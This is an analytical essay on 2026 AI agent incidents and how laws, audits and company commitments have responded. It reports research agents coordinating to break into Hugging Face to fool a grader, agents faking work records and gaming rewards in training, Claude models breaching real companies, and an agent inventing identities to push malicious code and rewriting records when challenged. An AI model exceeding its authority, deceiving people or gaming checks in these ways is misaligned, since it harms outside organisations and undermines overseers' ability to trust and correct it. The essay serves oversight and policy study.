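The agents didn't need to do any of this to get a good score. They had already found a way to calculate their flags, but they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so METR thinks the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

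### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so they could fool it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 focused mainly on the scoring, and about 30 on solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications closely and says the two aims were often hard to separate.

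In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to harm Hugging Face. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's own account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Individual scores don't explain everything, though. About a fifth of the 100 agents also cited helping other agents as a reason, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the shared work to others. Some risked their own results for the group, which makes them prosocial by Huang and colleagues' definition. This prosocial behavior made the group better at attacking an outsider. Training agents to care about one another could therefore be dangerous unless they also care about people outside the group.

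### Why the models share the blame

The strongest evidence for the alignment reading is that many agents exceeded their authority despite writing in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. Their instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag. One agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

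A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The models could therefore apply ethical limits, but those limits rarely stopped them. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

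Agents also tampered with the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, although the cases METR found were small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive OpenAI's staff.

Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one earlier exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program from its responses, but it found a way to copy the program, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems became more common during training that contributed to the research model. This is an example of the incomplete contract problem, because the reward depended on the result and didn't reliably penalise improper ways of getting it.

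### Why the organisation shares it too

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test. They saw the agents using the shared store to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

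The agents then overloaded the store, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI investigated and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how significant the messages between agents were.

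Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the timeline supports this.

A rule to stop a test whenever there is unexplained communication between agents could well have prevented the attack, even with the same models. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test. In June it had an alarm and a correct explanation, and the test continued.

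### Was it just bad engineering?

A third view is that the case shows poor engineering and is weak evidence about agents' goals. OpenAI had included impossible tasks, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service and removed its usual safeguards. It had also trained its models to work together when given an official tool for doing so, so the agents may have treated each other's messages as legitimate instructions. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances.

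OpenAI's later experiments give this view some support. When the company repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in its coding product, the agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose reputation is at stake. They are also weak evidence about the research model as OpenAI ran it, since developers have to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

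A system can be misaligned without a hidden plan or a desire for freedom, and the engineering view is right that nobody needs to assume the agents had either. OpenAI itself calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Much of the poor engineering was also poor alignment work, because it rewarded the wrong behaviour in training. Letting the June test continue was a management failure that better engineering of the model would not have corrected.

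### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

The institutional reading is stronger here. Each model had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional scenario. The test environment should have been sealed off, but a setup mistake left it connected to the internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models involved wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. An agent that attacks what it takes for a practice target is doing roughly what its developer asked. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

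The models' mistake still matters for alignment. They mistook real systems for a test and did damage they might otherwise have avoided, which is the reverse of recognising a test and behaving well in it. Developers could train agents to check whether a target is real before breaking in, as a more cautious agent would have done.

Supervision was slow as well. The earliest breach dates from April, but Anthropic only began its review on 23 July, after a competitor had admitted to a similar problem. It then acted quickly, stopping all its cyber tests the same day, identifying the three incidents by the next day and notifying the organisations on 27 July. Even so, the first organisation may have gone about three months without a warning.

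### Deception in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent altered earlier records when people questioned it and considered continuing under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

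The agent's use of invented identities is better evidence of misalignment than the Anthropic breaches, because nobody had told it to deceive a real person and it adapted its deception when challenged. But AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI, however, says its model's two actions broke limits in the test prompt. If so, that model disobeyed its instructions, whereas the agent with the invented identities mostly did things that no rule prohibited.

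A human tester would not need a written rule against deceiving a stranger into running malicious code. Such a rule is the kind of unwritten term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to understand. Institutions limited the harm in this case because the maintainer rejected the code and AISI ended the tests after its general monitoring detected the unusual network traffic. But the incident happened at a public body whose job is to find such risks, so moving tests from companies to outside inspectors doesn't by itself make the tests safe.

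### Pauses, containment and outside investigators

In each case, the company first responded by stopping tests or training. OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July, and five days later it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training.

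A pause prevents further harm and gives staff time to make fixes, but the models can cause the same trouble afterwards if nothing else changes. The September incident suggests that OpenAI's first fixes were incomplete. It may also show that OpenAI had become quicker to notice a problem and stop.

Containment addresses the danger whatever the agents' motives. OpenAI has restricted its research systems' access to the internet and now runs high-risk agents in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. The agents in July found weaknesses nobody had known about, so OpenAI can't assume any one barrier will hold. It also plans to train models more thoroughly to respect limits, and to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training above which it will act.

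One change directly addresses the June decision. OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alarms, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is better than the one OpenAI seems to have followed in June, but it depends on staff obeying it when a pause is expensive.

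The outside investigation relied on the same kind of evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and could read the agents' raw reasoning. The agents had done little to disguise that reasoning, even while faking other records.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR says it mentioned every important redaction. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing, but it admits it considered whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

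The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. Outside investigators may be more independent than a company's own staff and still depend on the company's AI.

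After the attack, The Decoder reports, METR called on companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings. Companies have since offered to host embedded evaluators, and some politicians want new laws. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. The case was likely to raise questions about liability and about when companies must disclose such events, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

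### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

This decision needed both technical and institutional work. Researchers had to design a test that revealed the problem before customers used the model, and without that test the executives would have had little reason to delay. The executives then had to give up a planned release while competitors were launching their own models. In June, OpenAI's staff also had evidence of a problem, that agents were breaking out of their test environment, but the organisation carried on.

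The failed test is also more informative than a pass would have been, because a model is unlikely to fake a failure to stay within its limits. If a later version passes, OpenAI will have to find out whether it has improved or only learned to recognize the test. The decision was voluntary, so another company with the same result might not do the same.

### How common this is

The disclosed cases can't establish how often agents exceed their authority. Anthropic found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 out of 122, or about one in 12, a rate almost 2,000 times higher. The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of agent behavior, because AISI counted results from a single challenge in which agents had open internet access, while Anthropic searched a collection of runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

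The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent. They read the same messages and followed one another's lead, and most were copies of one model, so it may be more accurate to count them as one very large incident. Comparing Mythos 5's 17 actions with other models' totals requires knowing how many times each model ran. Several of the 17 could also have come from one run that went badly wrong.

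Disclosure makes comparison even harder, because a company that never searches for breaches will have none to report. Anthropic found its own by going back and searching. Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures within nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Evidence of less serious misbehaviour is broader. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and AISI found that every leading model it tested for cheating did cheat, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. But nobody knows how often cheating on a test leads to something as serious as attacking a stranger.

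All the break-ins and deception described here also took place in cybersecurity tests, where developers ask agents to attack systems and remove some of the usual protections. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but it could also be higher than anyone realises, because companies examine few ordinary sessions as closely as OpenAI and METR examined these. To estimate the rate, companies would have to use the same definition of an incident and report how many runs they searched, including those where they found nothing.

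## How laws, audits and company commitments have performed

A company that looks for incidents and publishes them takes staff away from its next model and may look more dangerous than its competitors. Economists have begun to study how far such pressure leads AI developers to neglect safety. Their economic models are simple, but they help show which laws and promises are likely to hold when caution puts a company at a disadvantage.

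### Why a careful company speeds up

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, which is worth a great deal, but leaves less for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by any one firm hurts them all.

A cruder version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose several firms have equal budgets. The first to build AGI earns $100 billion, unless its system causes a catastrophe, which costs every firm $100 billion. If the winner put 20 per cent of its budget into speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent, and so on for other shares. Each firm's chance of winning is

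its own share for speed ÷ the sum of all the firms' shares for speed.

If each firm picks the share that pays it best, given what the others do, they settle here:

| Number of firms | Share each puts into speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | $20bn gain |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | $0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | $9bn loss |

A firm that speeds up gets all the benefit of its better chance of winning, while all the firms share the extra danger. With more competitors, each firm starts with a smaller chance of winning, so it can take more from the others.

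When there are four firms, each expects to lose $9 billion by racing. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if one of the other three caused a catastrophe, and it would expect to lose $25 billion. In another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even winning has a negative expected value above a certain number of firms, and the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while they build it. They may also be sincere when they ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure on their own company.

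A commitment can help if competitors believe it. Suppose one of the two firms in the example binds itself to put only 10 per cent into speed. The other firm then does best by putting in about 15 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The committed firm's expected gain rises from $20 billion to $22 billion, and its rival's rises to $38 billion. However, once the rival has slowed down, the committed firm could earn more by going back up to about 18 per cent, so the arrangement depends on something that stops it from doing so.

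These results depend on the models' assumptions. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), adding players beyond the first two made the race less reckless. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. It would therefore be rash to merge AI companies for safety based on these models, especially since a merger would concentrate the power that Carvalho worries about.

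### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much more a common rule would achieve than one company's restraint. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. When they compete, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but not by as much. If the commercial prize is smaller, they may speed up in response to slight restraint.

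The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The common rule is extreme, leaving just 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. A rule that could delay the result by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

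In the model, a law that slows AI development is worth more when alignment research is productive, because delay reduces the danger only by giving researchers time to learn how to make AI safer. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would mean more months of living with dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down, whether they were competing or following a common rule.

### The laws so far

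Nearly all the laws that deal with the most advanced AI are too new to have much of a record. These are the main measures:

| Measure | Main duties | Who oversees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model. For the most powerful ones, also test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents | European Commission | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 |
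| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical incidents within 72 hours | A new state office called DIGIT | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, have a yearly outside audit | Attorney general and emergency agency receive the reports | Begins on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
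| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | The companies themselves | Six companies signed in September 2026 |

The European Commission has the strongest powers on this list. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

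The EU has been less firm about "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The duties for many of these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, The National Law Review reported. Some of the law's central duties will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

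American states have moved faster with narrower laws. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Such penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour and a half, whereas the EU's 3 per cent fine would cost it $600 million. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a $3 million fine deters only violations worth less than $1.5 million to the company. Skipping a month of safety tests before a major release could be worth far more. The state laws will probably do more by making companies put information on record than by fining them, because employees, journalists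 and courts can use that information to hold companies to account.

Which AI incidents go on record depends on how the law defines them. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody and showed little sign of trying to deceive OpenAI's staff, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack under this law.

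A shorter deadline also wouldn't have helped with the delay before OpenAI noticed its role. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, so a 72-hour limit that runs from discovery would have expired ten days after the attack ended. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, Illinois gives developers only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but developers still have to notice the incident first.

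### What an audit can check

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. The bill passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The attack on Hugging Face began five days later. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes the audits as checks on compliance and says they start in 2028.

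An audit of this kind can show whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people saw the results. That would have been useful at OpenAI, where staff correctly explained an alarm in June and let the test continue. But a company can fully comply with a weak plan. To judge whether the plan is adequate, an auditor needs to know which tests reveal dangerous behaviour, and this is harder when a model can recognise tests.

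Auditors can also fail because of who pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed different ways to oversee AI auditors. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a legal defence in lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but they would prefer the least demanding certifier, and victims might go uncompensated if the certifier was wrong. Neither bill became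 law in 2025. In November 2026 the state published further recommendations for AI safety legislation. They cover safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Promises that companies can take back

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House accord. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes it as a non-binding pledge to monitor their own systems' capabilities, use independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports from the monitoring and the audits.

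Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In the model, audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to put more effort into safety, but the companies would respond by racing faster. If every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 per cent. The accord could still help, because a board that reads an honest audit may stop something dangerous, but a company that ignored the audit would lose only its reputation.

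Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, included a voluntary promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company can easily defend its new position by arguing that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. But a close race is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners, so the promise now lapses in the circumstances that made it valuable. California's law wouldn't have prevented the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

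Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their training after the summer's incidents, though no law required them to. The pauses followed public embarrassment, lasted weeks, and ended when the companies chose. They are good evidence that developers will stop to fix a particular fault, but weak evidence that they would pause for a year while a competitor caught up.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down and host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI promised to match it. It isn't clear whether either company had such evaluators by December 2026. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, asks how companies would select them. It also matters whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish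 their findings without permission. METR's investigators could do neither freely during their six days at OpenAI. A permanent evaluator would see more but also have more reason to stay on good terms with the host.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which has put some of its safety information under older and stronger rules. CBS News reports that almost a third of the company's November filing for investors dealt with risks, including those its models could pose. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing. But securities law protects people who buy the shares, and a company can comply by describing a danger accurately without reducing it.

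### Preparing for harm that gets through

Other institutions don't need to control AI developers. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a capability becomes harder to restrict as it gets cheaper and more people can build it. They want society to get better at avoiding harmful uses, defending against those that occur and remedying the damage. To counter AI-assisted hacking of hospitals, for example, police could pursue the hackers, hospitals could fix weak software, and backup systems could keep patients alive during an attack. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has left its test environment. They help much less against a system that can defeat all the defences at once.

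Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach but acknowledge, in an October 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments have followed it badly. Their first example is pandemics. A group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in a 2019 report that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The group estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year.

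Preparing the whole world would cost about $8 billion to $15 billion a year. A pandemic that cost five per cent of the 2019 world economy would cause a loss of more than $4 trillion. If preparation prevented only half of that loss, it would pay for itself even if such a pandemic came once in 140 years, without counting any of the deaths. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but most were never put into practice. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this is mainly because voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for prevention.

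They think cybersecurity is in a worse state because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Companies and insurers keep everyday losses manageable, but markets underprice rare disasters. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, but they think Amodei's warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet at least deserves study.

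This record supports spending more on resilience, because governments have left cheap and well-understood measures undone. It also suggests that another expert report would achieve little, since lack of knowledge was seldom the problem. Governments can act very fast once a disaster has begun. Companies backed by large amounts of public money won authorisation for COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak. That speed depended on decades of earlier research, and the vaccines came after the virus had killed more than a million people. A similar recovery would be possible after some AI accidents, but not after a permanent loss of control.

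Public attention to AI may be changing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a per cent of people named AI or advancing computer technology as the most important issue. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at November's US midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The questions differed, and many of those voters may have been thinking about a data centre near their home. Even so, politicians who want to act on AI safety have a better opening than they had a year ago.

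### Who shapes the rules

Critics of regulation often say that the industry will end up writing it, and there is some evidence for this in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

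In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. The White House wrote to the state Senate's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia went on to defeat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

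The industry has also lost several contests. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The race model also gives a reason not to treat every rule that companies support as a sign of capture, because a company may want to be safer but fall behind its rivals if it acts alone. A better test for capture is whether a rule binds the companies that asked for it and lets outsiders check that they comply.

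Proposals for an industry-run standards body do badly by that test. Ramos objects that companies would have too much influence over how the body operates and who pays for it. She also notes that an agreement among developers to slow down might count as collusion under US competition law. A government rule would avoid both problems, but governments need staff who understand the systems. Under an executive order, the US government asks developers for access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Ramos thinks that assessing a model that quickly would take far more public expertise than exists now. New York has begun to build some, with a university centre that will evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so its independence will depend partly on the donors.

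### One country or fifty states

Companies complain that every state has its own rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the same trade association, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The problem is smaller for frontier AI, because the state laws resemble one another and cover few companies. A developer can meet both New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit by reporting within 72 hours.

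Congress could settle the matter with a national law, but it hasn't passed one. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which laws are weaker, and this won't always be obvious, since one state might require faster reports and another more thorough audits. Democrats will control both houses from January, but some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdiction. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

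Even a good American law wouldn't cover developers elsewhere, and other countries can't be confident that one will pass. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. An opinion piece in IPS Journal argues that governments can build such bodies quickly when they want to. They created the International Energy Agency in 1974, about a year after the oil embargo, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. The piece also recommends copying how the OECD's anti-bribery agreement is monitored. Member countries approve each national assessment by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block criticism of itself.

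Those precedents had an advantage that AI governance lacks. The countries that set up the energy agency all imported oil and wanted protection from the same shortage, while the United States and China each hope to lead in AI. The two governments' September agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents is a start, but it places no limits on either country.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who think middle powers have more influence than they use. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU to act together. These countries would admit an AI product to their markets only if its developer had tested it before release and passed an independent audit. They could also share laboratories and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on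 a plan by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Losing all those customers would be costly for a developer, so the threat could work without American consent. It works best on products, though. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI wasn't selling, and a test of finished products would have missed it. The coalition would have to make market access depend on audits of what a developer does inside its own laboratories. California already requires developers' safety frameworks to cover the internal use of their models. The coalition's members would also need to stay united. A country that let in a powerful model the others had refused would gain an advantage over them, at least for a while, and each member would know that the others were tempted to do this.

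## How to divide people and money

A government that joined such a coalition would have to pay for inspectors and laboratories with money it could otherwise spend on alignment research. Foundations, AI companies and people choosing a career face similar choices. They need to know what the next researcher or the next million dollars would add to what others already do. Asking what AI safety should "focus" on doesn't help them much, since few people want everyone to do the same thing.

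### What ten more points would add

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 60 per cent chance of success and institutions have a 30 per cent chance, independently of each other. If a good outcome requires both, its chance is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. If either is enough, things go badly only when both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72 per cent. Extra effort could raise one of the two starting chances by ten percentage points:

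| | A good outcome requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improves | 18% | 72% |
| Alignment rises to 70% | 21% | 79% |
| Institutions rise to 40% | 24% | 76% |

When safety requires both institutions and alignment to succeed, improving institutions adds six points and improving alignment adds three. When either is enough, improving institutions adds four points and improving alignment adds seven. The advice reverses because institutions fail 70 per cent of the time. If safety requires both, better alignment can't help when institutions fail. If either is enough, that is the only time it helps. Someone who thinks the two situations are equally likely has no reason to prefer either investment, because each adds five points on average.

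Whether prevention requires both technical alignment and institution-building depends on the harm. Either a model that respected its limits or a team that stopped the test in June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing harm from a system that can deceive its overseers, and that a careless competitor could copy, probably requires both kinds of work.

Ten points may also cost far more on one side than on the other. If safety requires both, institutions are the better investment only if a dollar spent on them buys more than half as many points as a dollar spent on alignment. Suppose a law takes four years to pass and come into force, and there is a 50 per cent chance that dangerous systems arrive sooner. The expected gain from institutions then falls from six points to three, which is no better than the gain from alignment research that has an immediate effect.

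The starting chances are guesses. Alignment might be easy, with a 100 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 20 per cent chance. If these are equally likely, the average is still 60 per cent, and improving institutions still looks better when safety requires both. But if alignment is hard, improving institutions adds only two percentage points, while improving alignment adds three. A study that showed whether alignment is easy or hard could therefore change the decision. In this example, though, knowing the answer first would raise the average gain only from 6 points to 6.5, which isn't worth a long delay.

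### How many people work on each

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September of that year, is the most detailed staff count. It estimates that 67 technical safety organisations have about 600 full-time equivalent staff, and that 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy have about 500. The same analyst had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The newer analysis gives governance a growth rate of about 30 per cent a year, which would have slightly more than doubled its staff in three years. A fuller list of organisations probably explains much of the remaining increase, so comparing the two counts probably overstates governance's rise from a quarter of the field to nearly half.

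The analyst guessed each organisation's figure intuitively from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as the analyst discovers more people, and suggested that the true technical figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The governance figure may be too high in places. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone at the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt specifically with governing transformative AI.

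The two lists also don't match the two sides of this dispute. The technical list includes METR's 31 staff and 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, although regulators and auditors need the kind of tests they run. The governance list leaves out competition authorities, courts and hospital security teams, which would do much of the work that institutional writers have in mind. Neither list includes engineers who train a model to follow instructions as part of an ordinary product job.

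That makes companies especially hard to count. The analysis gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Readers thought these figures were too low. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. An airliner on that route can seat a few hundred people, so even this alarming comparison allows for several times the 90 counted in the analysis.

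Some organisations have switched from one kind of work to the other, or do both. MIRI is listed with ten technical staff until 2024 and five advocacy staff since then. The Center for AI Safety has five people on each list.

### Who pays for it

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. Fox started from an estimate of at most $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error.

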